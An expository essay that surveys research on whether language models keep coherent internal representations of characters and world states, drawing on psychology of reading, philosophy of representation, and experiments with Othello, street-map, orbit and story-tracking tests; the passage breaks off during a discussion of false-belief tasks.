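# Do language models have a coherent internal model of characters, and how can it be tested?

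## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program trained to predict how a text continues. Such programs answer questions about novels, write stories and converse as an assistant, so much of the text they process concerns people, real or invented. What happens inside the program when it processes such text is still disputed. It may build a record of each person's traits and beliefs and use it for every later sentence, or it may have no such record and still produce sentences that are mostly consistent with one another.

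In one story, the narrator introduces Mary as a strict vegetarian, and some paragraphs later she orders a cheeseburger at a restaurant. Psychologists devised stories like this for human readers, and de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025) later gave them to language models in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*. What would a model need to represent about Mary to detect the contradiction?

Suppose a story says that Mary is vegetarian, and several paragraphs later she orders a cheeseburger. To notice the inconsistency, a language model would need to attach "vegetarian" to Mary and not to her friend. Researchers call this link between someone and their own attributes *binding*. If the friend orders the cheeseburger, nothing is wrong, even though the text is nearly the same. The model would also need to draw an *implication*, something that follows from a fact about Mary without being stated.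 The story never says that she refuses cheeseburgers, so the model has to infer this from general knowledge about diets and beef. It would also need to keep the fact available for several paragraphs and update it if the story changes. If Mary has given up her diet in the meantime, for example on a doctor's advice, the order is in character.

A program that had learned only which words tend to appear together could give a low probability to Mary ordering a cheeseburger, because "cheeseburger" is an unlikely word in a passage about a vegetarian. But it would probably also give a low probability to her friend ordering one, which would be wrong.

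An *entity* is anything that a text introduces and refers back to, including objects such as a box or a key. A *character* here means an entity with traits, beliefs, aims and feelings. *Entity tracking* means following how an entity's state changes as events happen. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) gives the simple example of a box that holds only a key. When someone takes the key out, the reader infers, without being told, that the box is now empty.

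### How a transformer reads a text

Almost all modern language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network that *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains step by step. The program first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks; "unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness". It replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes roughly what the token could mean. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*. In each layer, an *attention* step brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a second step processes each vector separately. For example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features after attention brings in information from an earlier "baseball". After the last layer, the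 program converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Each layer computes a result from the vector it receives and adds that result to the vector, so each token position carries a running sum called the *residual stream*. Course notes from the Bau Lab, a research group that studies the internals of neural networks, trace the term to the AI company Anthropic. The numbers that the model computes at each token and layer are its *activations*. Its weights are the parameters that training has fixed, and reading a story does not change them. So if a model holds any information about a character named Mary who appears in no training text, that information should be in the activations. For Sherlock Holmes, the weights may also hold a good deal of information from training.

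*Some intuitions about transformers* (Arora, 2022) describes attention as moving information from one token to another, with later layers building on what earlier ones have moved. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, one attention head (a unit within a layer that moves information this way) copies information about each token to the token after it. A head in a later layer can use the copy to find where the current word occurred before, and then make the word that followed it there more likely to come next. If a story has mentioned Mary Okafor once, this mechanism makes "Okafor" likely after the next "Mary", even though nothing in the mechanism represents Mary as a person.

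In the standard design, every layer can draw at every new token on the whole context, meaning all the text so far up to some maximum length. Human readers have no comparable access to earlier text as they read. Kintsch and Rawson, in *Comprehension*, put the capacity of human short-term memory at about four chunks, and Graesser and Zwaan note that readers usually retain the exact wording of only the latest clause. A person can leaf back to check what Mary eats, but has to stop reading to do it.

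This difference changes what a correct answer shows. Before transformers, the dominant design was the recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and updates a single fixed-size vector at each step. Keller and Eisenmann point out that such a network, reading a novel, must compress or overwrite information from the early chapters. If page 1 says that Mary eats no meat, the text never repeats it, and the network answers a question about her diet correctly on page 200, then the vector must have held the fact since page 1, because the network has nowhere else to store it. The same answer from a transformer doesn't show that the model carried the fact forward, because the activations for the sentence about Mary's diet are still available and attention can retrieve information from them when the question is asked.

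Characters who change add a further complication. When a model processes text from left to right, new text doesn't alter the vectors at earlier tokens. If chapter one calls Mary a vegetarian and she gives up the diet in chapter three, the vectors at "vegetarian" stay the same. Any update has to appear at later tokens or in how attention weighs the two passages. De Langis and colleagues suggest that a model may also encode a clash at the token where it occurs, where attention can reach it, without passing it on to the tokens that follow.

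### How people keep track of people in a text

Linguists took up a version of this problem before any machine could read a story. In *Discourse Referents*, a paper for a computational linguistics conference, Karttunen (1969) imagined a device that reads text. Karttunen argued that the device must at least open a record for every individual the text mentions, whether a person, an object or an event, and add the information the text gives about it. Deciding which phrases need a new record is difficult. "It is black" can follow "Bill has a car" but not "Bill doesn't have a car", because the negative sentence leaves no car for "it" to refer to. Under Karttunen's definition, an indefinite phrase such as "a car" establishes a *discourse referent* if and only if it justifies a later pronoun or definite phrase that refers to the same thing. The referent need not be real, so a text that mentions a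 unicorn Bill saw can go on to describe its gold mane. Some referents exist only in one person's account. If Bill says he saw a lion and claims that it had escaped from the zoo, the device has to record the lion as part of the world according to Bill, which the narrator may not share. Fraurud (1990) could already describe as popular the view that understanding a text consists of building a model containing such referents.

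A record for Mary with the entry "vegetarian" does not conflict with a later entry "ordered a cheeseburger" until something connects the two. Psychologists attribute that connection to the *situation model*, a term Van Dijk and Kintsch introduced in 1983 for the reader's representation of "the events, actions, persons, and in general the situation, a text is about" (quoted in Gernsbacher). Kintsch distinguished it from the *textbase*, the meaning that the text itself expresses. Kintsch and Rawson give the example of a passage on the valves of the heart. A reader who has only the textbase might reproduce the passage by rote and could report that it is about valves, but could not draw correct inferences about how the heart works. Those inferences require combining the text with prior knowledge, as readers do when they take the door in "Fred parked the car. He locked the door" to be the car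 door. Readers do not draw every available inference, though. Many who are told that Fred is taller than Mary and Mary taller than Tim will not compare Fred with Tim unless someone asks, and it would be odd to demand more of a language model.

Readers' mistakes are part of the evidence that they represent situations as well as sentences. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, describe a 1972 experiment in which people heard that three turtles rested *on* a floating log and a fish swam beneath *them*. Many later believed they had heard that the fish swam beneath *it*. People who had heard that the turtles rested *beside* the log rarely made this mistake. The two versions describe the same scene if the turtles are on the log, but not if they are beside it. On Zwaan and Radvansky's account, a reader sets up a mental marker for each person and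 attaches new information to it. (They call the marker a "token", which is unrelated to a transformer's tokens.) When Peter takes the elevator to the fifth floor and then goes to talk to his professor, the reader places Peter in a building, gives him a goal, adds a marker for the professor and probably infers that Peter is a student. The *current model* comes from the present sentence, the *integrated model* comes from all earlier sentences, and *updating* is the process of working the current model into the integrated one. Readers link the two models along five dimensions: time, space, causation, motivation and the people involved.

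Readers' models appear to include traits, since readers slow down when a character they know to be a vegetarian orders a hamburger. But when Zwaan and Radvansky wrote, they saw no strong evidence that readers spontaneously keep track of locations, and they knew of no research on what happens in the reader's model when a character's mood changes. Psychologists still use the concept, and *From Words to Worlds*, a review of twenty-five years of work, describes how it has been extended to films, comics and everyday events. When it is used as a standard for language models, it should be read as a theory of what readers build when they understand a text well, not as a claim that every reader keeps a full inventory for every character.

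### The character in the story and the character that speaks

When someone asks a chat model for a story about Mary, there are two characters to distinguish. Mary is the character the text describes, and the *persona* is the character the model speaks as. By default the persona is an assistant with a certain manner and opinions, but a user can ask the model to speak as a ship's captain, or as Mary herself.

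Story characters and the assistant call for different tests. The story fixes the facts about Mary, so a researcher can change one of them and see what follows. The assistant's traits come largely from training, so its behaviour could stay the same across a long conversation without the model drawing on anything in that conversation. A model might also keep twenty characters distinct in a novel but describe the assistant's own preferences inconsistently.

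### Three explanations of a consistent answer

Suppose a model has read a long story about Mary and correctly answers that she would turn down the cheeseburger. *Surface consistency* means that the model reached an answer that agrees with the story through word association or copying, without using a representation of Mary. *Retrieval on demand* means that the model works out the fact from the earlier text only when the question requires it. A *maintained state* is a representation of what is currently true of Mary, which the model updated as it read, before any question came.

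Swapping the diets of Mary and her friend can reveal surface consistency, because the words stay almost the same while the right answer changes. Retrieval on demand and a maintained state can both still produce the right answer every time. To tell them apart, researchers need evidence from inside the model at a point in the text before the question. More than one explanation can also be true of the same model, which might keep a running state for where Mary is and look up what she eats only when food is mentioned. Whether retrieval on demand counts as a model of Mary depends on what one requires of a representation.

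### Tools for looking inside

Two stories are enough to introduce the main methods. Mary is a vegetarian in one and a steak lover in the other. The stories are otherwise identical, and both end with the unfinished sentence "At the diner Mary ordered the". Researchers call two texts that differ only in the fact under test a *minimal pair*.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a fact out of a model's activations. Here, they would record the activations at the final "Mary" in many such pairs of stories and train the probe on some of the stories to tell vegetarians from steak lovers. They would then check whether it sorts the remaining stories correctly.

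*Activation patching* replaces activations in one run of the model with those from another, to see whether the output changes as predicted. Here researchers would copy the activations at the final "Mary" from the vegetarian story into the run on the steak story, and check whether "salad" becomes more likely relative to "steak" as the next word.

*Steering* means adding a fixed vector (a chosen direction) to the model's activations to push its behaviour one way. Researchers could take the average difference in activations between the vegetarian runs and the steak runs, add it while the model processes a story that leaves Mary's diet open, and see whether she orders the salad.

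## What would count as a model of a character

If the probe for Mary's diet works, even on new stories, then the model's internal states contain that information. But the model might not use it when writing about Mary, and one fact about her diet is much less than a model of a person. Philosophers have proposed criteria that address both gaps.

### Criteria for a representation

Machine-learning researchers often call any internal state of a network a "representation". Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses the word more narrowly, for a state that helps explain why a model succeeds or fails at a task. On this account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the pattern can misrepresent the property.

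*Information* means that a probe can predict the property from the activations on new inputs. This is a weak requirement. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that smoke carries information about fire, but few people would say that smoke has a model of fire.

*Use* means that the model draws on the information to do its task. A probe might read Mary's diet perfectly from the activations at the end of the sentence that introduces her, even if later layers don't use those activations to predict her order. Harding's test *ablates* the information. Researchers change the activations so that the probe can no longer detect Mary's diet, then check whether the model's answers get worse.

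*Misrepresentation* means that the activations could in principle be wrong about the property. Say Mary stops being vegetarian in chapter three, but the probe still finds "vegetarian" afterwards and the model has her refuse a steak. If researchers then change the activations to represent the true value (Harding calls this the *correct* intervention) and the model has Mary accept the steak, one wrong representation explains the mistake. In an example Harding invented, GPT-3 reads that "the doctor told the patient she was unwell" and answers that the patient was unwell, but with "he" in place of "she" it answers that the doctor was. One possible explanation is that the model represents the doctor as male.

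*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which a general account should avoid. Whatever its philosophical standing, the condition seems worth keeping for testing characters, because a mistake that researchers can trace to a wrong entry and repair is unusually good evidence. The objection about tasks suggests that a test needs more than one kind of question, since activations that guide what Mary orders may play no part when the model describes how a friend plans a dinner for her.

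### Criteria for beliefs about a character

Harding's conditions apply to one property at a time, but a character has many properties that ought to fit together. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four standards for something more general, an internal representation of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein define this as a mechanism that marks a claim as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. The relevant beliefs here are the model's beliefs about Mary. Mary's own beliefs, some of which may be false, are further facts about her that the model must keep separate from what is true in the story.

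The first standard is *accuracy*. The representation should mostly be right on questions that have a known answer and that the model ought to get right. For Mary, these are questions the story settles, such as whether she eats meat. Accuracy alone can mislead, because other properties often coincide with truth in the test data. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann re-examined probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. The original data contained no negated sentences, and when they added some, the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. A probe for Mary's diet could fail in the same way if it responds to the word "vegetarian" and the new story contains "Mary is no vegetarian".

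*Coherence* requires that the model's beliefs be consistent, that they stay the same when a claim is reworded, and that the same method of reading them work on combinations of claims. If the model treats it as true that Mary eats no meat, it should treat it as false that she eats beef. But coherence is not enough on its own, because many things other than truth are coherent, including what most Westerners believe, which is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples. In a story, Mary's mother's beliefs about her could be just as consistent and still be wrong.

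*Uniformity* requires that the representation take the same form across subjects, so that a method developed on Mary's diet also works on her job and friendships. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this requirement as pragmatic, because a model could track the truth piecemeal and still in a sense have beliefs, but researchers would have no general method for reading them. They cite weak evidence against uniformity in real models, where the direction in the activations that separates true from false statements about cities differs between positive and negative phrasings.

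Their standard of *use* resembles Harding's but is harder to test. In their example, researchers push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model then advises someone to take a newspaper out into the rain. The same test for Mary would push "Mary is a vegetarian" towards falsehood and look for changes in what she orders, what her host buys and how she reacts to the smell of bacon. The test is harder because the effect of a belief depends on what the model is doing. A model could rely on the same fact about Mary when writing a truthful narrator and a lying one, yet produce opposite sentences.

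None of these standards covers change over time. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss how a model's beliefs might change as it reads, but they leave open which rules those changes should follow, partly because researchers had not yet made sophisticated attempts to measure them. This gap is serious for characters, because a good model of a character has to change when the character does.

### What the three explanations predict

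The criteria are easier to apply as changes that a researcher can make to a story or to a run of the model. The table shows what surface consistency, retrieval on demand and a maintained state, each in its pure form, predict for five such changes.

| Change | Surface consistency | Retrieval on demand | Maintained state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trait is paraphrased: Mary "has not touched meat since she was twelve" | The answer weakens if the new words have weaker links to the expected ones | The answer holds | The answer holds |
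| The character has a different name throughout | The answer shifts if it came from associations with the old name | The answer holds | The answer holds |
| The trait is only implied: Mary asks whether the soup contains chicken stock | The answer is unreliable and follows whatever the nearby words suggest | The answer is right if the model draws the inference when asked; a probe may find no trace of the trait before that | The answer is right, and a probe can read the trait at later mentions of Mary before any question |
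| The distance between the trait and the question grows | The answer weakens as nearer words outweigh earlier ones | The answer holds while attention finds the right passage; similar passages about other people cause errors | Distance alone matters little, though the model may lose track when there is a lot to keep up to date |
| Researchers change the relevant activations | No change at Mary's name alters the answers about her and leaves those about her friend alone | Changes at the original passage alter the answer; changes at later mentions of Mary do little | Changes at later mentions of Mary alter the answer, even if the original passage stays as it was |

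Tests that use paraphrasing, renaming or implication mainly detect consistency that is only superficial. Increasing the distance between a fact and the question about it is a weaker test than it seems, because attention can retrieve information from much earlier in the text. Distinguishing retrieval from a maintained state therefore requires examining the activations. A later section discusses whether models rely on retrieval or a maintained state. Probe results also need controls, because a classifier with enough training can learn to compute the answer itself.

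### Whether reliable behaviour is enough

Some philosophers would say that the last row of the table is irrelevant. Daniel Dennett gives the best-known defence of this position. He argues that a system has beliefs if others can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. If the assumption that a model takes Mary for a vegetarian predicts everything the model writes about her, then the model does take her for one, whatever mechanism produces the text. Herrmann and Levinstein mention related views from decision theorists, who reconstruct an agent's beliefs from its preferences, and from Donald Davidson and David Lewis, who held that an interpreter must assume a speaker is largely right, or at least reasonable, to make sense of any of the speaker's beliefs.

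Opponents require a particular kind of structure inside the system. The philosopher Nicholas Shea describes a family of theories in which representations are internal entities that have some exploitable relation to the world, such as correlation or correspondence, and that interact in algorithms to perform a task. On such a view, two models could write the same sentences about Mary even though only one of them represents her.

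Keller and Eisenmann cite the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that a full account of an information-processing system has to cover the problem it solves, the procedure it follows and the physical machinery that runs the procedure. In Marr's terms, surface consistency, retrieval on demand and a maintained state are different procedures for the same problem. A Dennettian can accept that they differ but deny that the difference affects whether the model has beliefs about Mary, while a structuralist thinks the difference may settle that question.

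Herrmann and Levinstein take a middle position. They accept that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations, but they look inside language models because behaviour provides less evidence about a model's beliefs than about a person's. Researchers can learn which of two claims, P or Q, a person thinks is more likely by offering a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. A language model can't collect the dollar and may not care about money. But researchers can read and edit every number in the model, which nobody can do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein also argued that a model's behaviour is too limited to support much interpretation, because it only outputs token probabilities and doesn't plan far ahead. This argument is weaker now that developers run models as agents on long tasks, though the advantage of access to a model's internals remains.

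In practice, the dispute depends on how much behaviour one examines. A language model that answers ten questions about Mary correctly might fail the eleventh, and a Dennettian would count that failure too. So it matters whether ordinary measures, such as how often the language model's next word is acceptable, would reveal that its model of the situation is missing or muddled. This is hard to test with stories, because nobody can write down Mary's complete state. Board games, street maps and planets are better suited to it, and researchers have used all three.

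### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can therefore change squares far from where the disc lands. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves, written as tokens that each stand for a square where a player can place a disc. The training data included neither the rules nor pictures of the board.

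After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the model's preferred next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain this. There are four possible opening moves, and when Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of them from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then looked for the board in the activations. Linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations, got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer. With slightly more complex probes, the error fell to 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the same method on an untrained network. To test whether the model used this information, they changed the activations until the probe's output was a board that differed in one square, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal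 moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 cases, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. In another 1,000 cases, they chose boards that no legal game can reach, and the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. Associations between moves are unlikely to explain these results, because the model had never been trained on a game that led to such a board.

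Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they classified discs as black or white, while the model represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, against about 75% for black, white and empty. Adding the vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations changed the predicted moves about as effectively as the more complicated method had, with 0.10 errors on average. Similarly, in work on characters, if a probe fails to find "Mary trusts Tom", the model may have no such record, or it may store the relation in terms that the researchers didn't think of.

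The Othello model meets Harding's conditions about as well as any system so far. Its activations carry information about the board, the model uses that information, and editing the board in the activations leads the model to predict moves that are legal on the edited board. But the result doesn't show that the model updates a stored board from move to move. Nanda and colleagues stress that a transformer can't apply one update after another, since it would need as many layers as the game has moves. Instead, it works out the board at each token from the whole list of moves so far. Because the model has to predict a move at every token, it always needs the board, so Othello can't show whether a model maintains a state or retrieves it only when needed.

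### Streets and seating plans

Vafa, Chen and colleagues explain in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) why a high rate of legal moves proves little. They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where players drop discs into any column that isn't full and continue until the grid is full. A program that chooses a column at random has no information about the board, but its choice is legal in more than 99% of positions.

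Their remedy comes from a theorem about systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Two different states may allow the same next step, but some longer continuation will be possible from one and impossible from the other. For example, suppose Mary is vegetarian and Tom is allergic to beef. Both will turn down a cheeseburger, but if the waiter then offers roast chicken, Tom may accept and Mary should not. A test that stops at the cheeseburger doesn't show whether the model has distinguished the two characters.

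Two measures follow from this. *Compression* takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. *Distinction* takes two sequences that lead to different states and looks at the continuations allowed after one but not the other. Its recall is the share of the true differences that the model reproduces, and its precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. Both measures need only the model's output, so they are behavioural tests, but they are far more demanding than checking the next token.

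Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers they trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They based the trips on taxi records. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with noise added to imitate traffic, and a third from random wandering. The first two columns give results for the usual tests, and the rest give results for the new ones. A perfect score is 1.

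| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with noise | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first model found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination. Its compression score means that when two routes led to the same intersection with the same destination ahead, the model's predictions of where a driver could go next differed between the routes nine times out of ten. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-route model's directions. It contained streets with impossible orientations and others that would have to cross over neighbouring streets on bridges. When they added mistakes to correct directions at the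 same rate as the model's, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional mistakes don't explain how inaccurate the model's map was.

The defects had practical consequences. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, the share of trips it completed validly fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced 10% of turns, the share fell to 6%. The random-route model still completed 93% of trips when they replaced half of its turns.

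They also re-tested Li and colleagues' Othello models. The model trained on random games did well on compression and distinction. A second model, trained on championship games, did badly on both and failed immediately when they forced unexpected moves on it. The usual tests had shown little difference between the two. Training data therefore seems to matter a good deal, which may make it harder to learn models of characters from fiction. A novel, like a championship game, is made by people with a purpose, and it leaves out most of what its characters could have done. But a language model's training text is far more varied than a collection of Othello games.

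One of their tests is closer to stories. They gave eight language models facts about three people in three seats, such as who sits two places from whom. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the facts fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different lists of facts left the same arrangements possible, GPT-4 often gave different answers about which further statements could be true. Its compression score, which measures this consistency, was 0.21. The best score in their results was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, although they write that no model scored above 40%. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

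Compression applies only roughly to characters, because people rarely arrive at exactly the same state by different routes. Mary should refuse the steak whether she never ate meat or gave it up last year, but if she gave it up she may miss it, and a good writer would use that. A fair test can therefore include only questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the difference in history.

### Planetary orbits

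In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how a model generalises when it learns something new. Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the geometry of their orbits. Newton's laws explained those orbits through forces and also applied to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the coordinates of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits accurately even in systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a few examples in which the answer was the gravitational force on the planet. If the model had already organised its predictions around Newton's laws, those examples should have been enough for it to learn to predict the force.

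The predicted forces were poor. When Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described them, they got a law of gravity that made no physical sense, and a different law for each slice of the data. The variation between slices is the most damaging finding. A model that predicts orbits without forces might still have a coherent but more limited account, as Kepler did, but a model whose implied law changes with the sample has no single account, at least for this task.

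The general method, called an *inductive bias probe*, doesn't depend on physics. Researchers assign an arbitrary label to each state, show the model a few labelled examples, and see how it labels the rest. They repeat this with many random assignments. A model that respects the state gives the same label to inputs that share a state, and a model that distinguishes states usually gives different labels to inputs that don't. In Othello, models tended to group positions by which moves were legal next rather than by the arrangement of the discs. This is the same error as treating Mary and Tom alike because neither wants the cheeseburger.

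The method also works for stories. An innkeeper might give green cards to only some guests, and the choice happens to match who eats meat. If the model correctly extends the pattern to Mary, whose diet was mentioned only in chapter one, then it can use information about her diet for a purpose that no training text could have covered.

Researchers are still arguing about why the orbit model failed. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that forces did not emerge even with training sets as large as 20 billion tokens, and its central question is why. Other recent papers define more precisely what counts as a world model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes it as ideally a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves the relations between the things it maps. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that researchers have converged on a looser working definition, an internal representation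 from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that produced the data. Its experiments use several versions of Othello in which the same list of moves leads to different boards. Similarly, stories could show a character doing the same thing in different circumstances. Mary might refuse a drink because she is an alcoholic in recovery or because she suspects poison, and only a model with some record of the circumstances would continue the two stories differently.

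### Many partial models

The changing laws of gravity fit a broader claim in the online essay *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World*, which argues that language models contain many implicit models of different subjects and switch between them as the context changes, much as an improvising actor switches roles. People also switch between models. For example, a biologist thinking about a hormone uses rules of thumb instead of working through the chemistry. But the essay argues that people mostly understand which model applies when, whereas language models switch inconsistently. Its example is a question about the kinetic energy of a bludger, a flying ball from the Harry Potter books. A language model that answers such a question probably has no clear boundary between fantasy and fact.

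A commenter objected that the answer in the essay's screenshot placed bludgers in the Harry Potter universe, and that a physicist might gladly have answered the same way. The essay's author replied that language models do have models of the world, but that these are "a bunch of fragments". The bludger answer is weak evidence for that claim. Nanda and colleagues provide better evidence on a small scale. In the second half of an Othello game, their model often worked out the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. They suggest that it uses simpler shortcuts when few squares are left. Yet editing the model's internal board still changed its late-game moves as predicted, so the shortcuts seem to work alongside the board rather than replacing it.

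A model could also have separate, unconnected expectations about Mary for different kinds of scene. In a restaurant, it might expect her to order salad. At the doctor's, it might expect the doctor to tell a middle-aged patient with high cholesterol to cut down on steak. Each scene would read well on its own, so only a test that checks the same trait across different kinds of scene would reveal the inconsistency.

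Human readers also make do with an incomplete model. Drożdż and Heilbron cite 2002 research finding that people routinely rely on shallow, "good-enough" strategies. In their own experiment, people who read short stories and then said where an object had ended up were right only 75% to 79% of the time. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly argue that people's beliefs, though not perfectly coherent, are coherent enough for theories of belief to be useful.

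A thin model of Mary is a different failing from a fragmented one. A reader who has forgotten her diet will be unsure about it both in the restaurant and at the doctor's. A system whose model of her is fragmented would give confident answers in both places that contradict each other, even though the sentence about her diet is still in the text. People sometimes do this too, so a test has to give human readers and language models the same questions about the same character and compare how much each group's answers conflict.

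## Short-story tests of objects, beliefs and actions

An object's location is one of the easiest things to ask about in a story, because the text determines the answer and nobody has to interpret a personality. Beliefs and actions are harder to ask about, but they are more central to a character.

### Objects in boxes

In 2023 Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster published an influential test in which a text lists the contents of several boxes and then gives instructions that change them. Here is a small example in the same style:

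> Box 0 contains the painting, Box 1 contains the bell, Box 2 contains the guitar, Box 3 contains the stamp. Move the bell from Box 1 to Box 2. Put the watch into Box 1. Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 0.

The model has to give the final contents of each box. Box 0 holds the painting, the guitar and the bell, Box 1 holds the watch, Box 2 is empty and Box 3 still holds the stamp. The last instruction is the hardest because it doesn't name the objects. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) notes that following such instructions depends on what was in the box before.

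No instruction affects Box 3, so a model can get it right by copying the first sentence. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) therefore reports results separately by how many operations affect the box. It also compares models with a strong guessing baseline, which fills each box with up to three objects mentioned in the same clause as that box. A model that only associates "bell" with "Box 1" would do about as well as this baseline.

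According to Drożdż and Heilbron, models trained on text alone failed the task entirely, even at 175 billion parameters, and the first to succeed was GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained heavily on code. The 2024 follow-up found that a 13-billion-parameter model tracked robustly after 500 billion additional tokens of code, while a 7-billion-parameter model did so only after 2 trillion. Code might help because programs also assign values to named variables and then change them. But the box task itself resembles a program, so the finding may not apply to reading stories.

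Correct answers also don't show whether a model updates its record of each box as it reads or works back through the instructions when asked. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) investigates this question by looking inside the model, as a later section discusses.

### Objects in short stories

Drożdż and Heilbron wanted a test that people could do while reading normally. Their stories describe someone tidying a room, at five levels of complexity. At level one, Dora puts a book in a basket. At level two, a single object moves from one place to another. Level three has two objects and three places, level four has three objects, and level five has four objects in four places. In one level-four story, Anna puts a postcard in a box, notices a scarf in a basket, moves the scarf to a drawer, finds a watch there and puts the watch in the box.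 The question is where the postcard is.

A computer program filled in templates with names, objects and places, so the exact stories were new to the models. Forty-eight native English speakers read stories from the first four levels. They had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to read and answer the question, which discouraged them from treating the task as a logic puzzle. In half the main trials they typed the location, and in the other half they chose between two continuations, such as Emma later picking up her wallet "from the box" or "from the bag".

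People's accuracy fell from 87.2% at level one to 65.0% at level four when they typed the answer, and from 89.0% to 76.0% when they chose from options. These figures exclude participants who scored below 50% on a task, so they may slightly overstate accuracy. Harder stories are also longer, which could have explained the decline, so Drożdż and Heilbron asked about different objects within stories of the same level. How recently an object had appeared made no significant difference, which suggests that accuracy fell because people had more things to keep track of.

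A language model was scored as correct if it assigned a higher probability to the correct continuation. The smallest model in the Pythia family, with 70 million parameters, was right 53.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The largest, with 12 billion, reached 89.6%. According to Drożdż and Heilbron, Pythia matches people at 410 million parameters, far fewer than results on the box task had suggested. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, were almost perfect at every level. Larger models did better with one exception, the OLMo 2 base model with 32 billion parameters, which did worse than the one with 13 billion.

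A model might still predict that a key is in a box because keys and boxes often occur together. Drożdż and Heilbron therefore replaced the ordinary objects with invented words such as "pothlard" and "kel", and with things that can't be put in a drawer, such as a volcano or happiness. Accuracy stayed within three percentage points of accuracy on the standard stories. The models did treat the invented words as unusual, giving those stories probabilities at least 10¹⁷ times lower. Associations between particular objects and places therefore can't explain the models' accuracy.

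Copying is harder to rule out, because in each example story that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the sentence describing the object's last move also names where it ends up. A model could copy the location from that sentence when the question comes, without keeping a record of the room. At level one the model doesn't even need to do this, because the wrong continuation in their example mentions a drawer that hasn't appeared in the story. In the box task, the model has to say what a box contains, which requires combining several additions and removals. This difference may partly explain why much smaller models succeed at the stories.

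Tests that move objects can also show only a limited amount about characters. None of the answers depends on Dora's beliefs or wishes, and each move only replaces the object's previous location. By contrast, if Mary becomes a vegetarian, that may affect her next meal, her shopping and perhaps a quarrel with her father, the butcher. Drożdż and Heilbron chose moves because the right answer is never in doubt, and they don't claim that their models understand longer texts as people do.

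### False beliefs

A story can test whether a model tracks characters' beliefs when one character misses an event. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) reuses such a story from earlier work. David stores some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. Marta moves the wine to the fridge while he is gone. David comes home and wants to put out the wine. The test question is where he thinks it is.

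This is a *false-belief task*, which psychologists introduced in 1983 to study when children understand that other people can be wrong. It tests *theory of mind*, the ability to represent and reason about mental states. To answer correctly, a reader has to keep track of where the wine is separately from where David thinks it is. Karttunen's imaginary reading device likewise had to separate the facts of the story from Bill's claim that his lion had escaped from the zoo.

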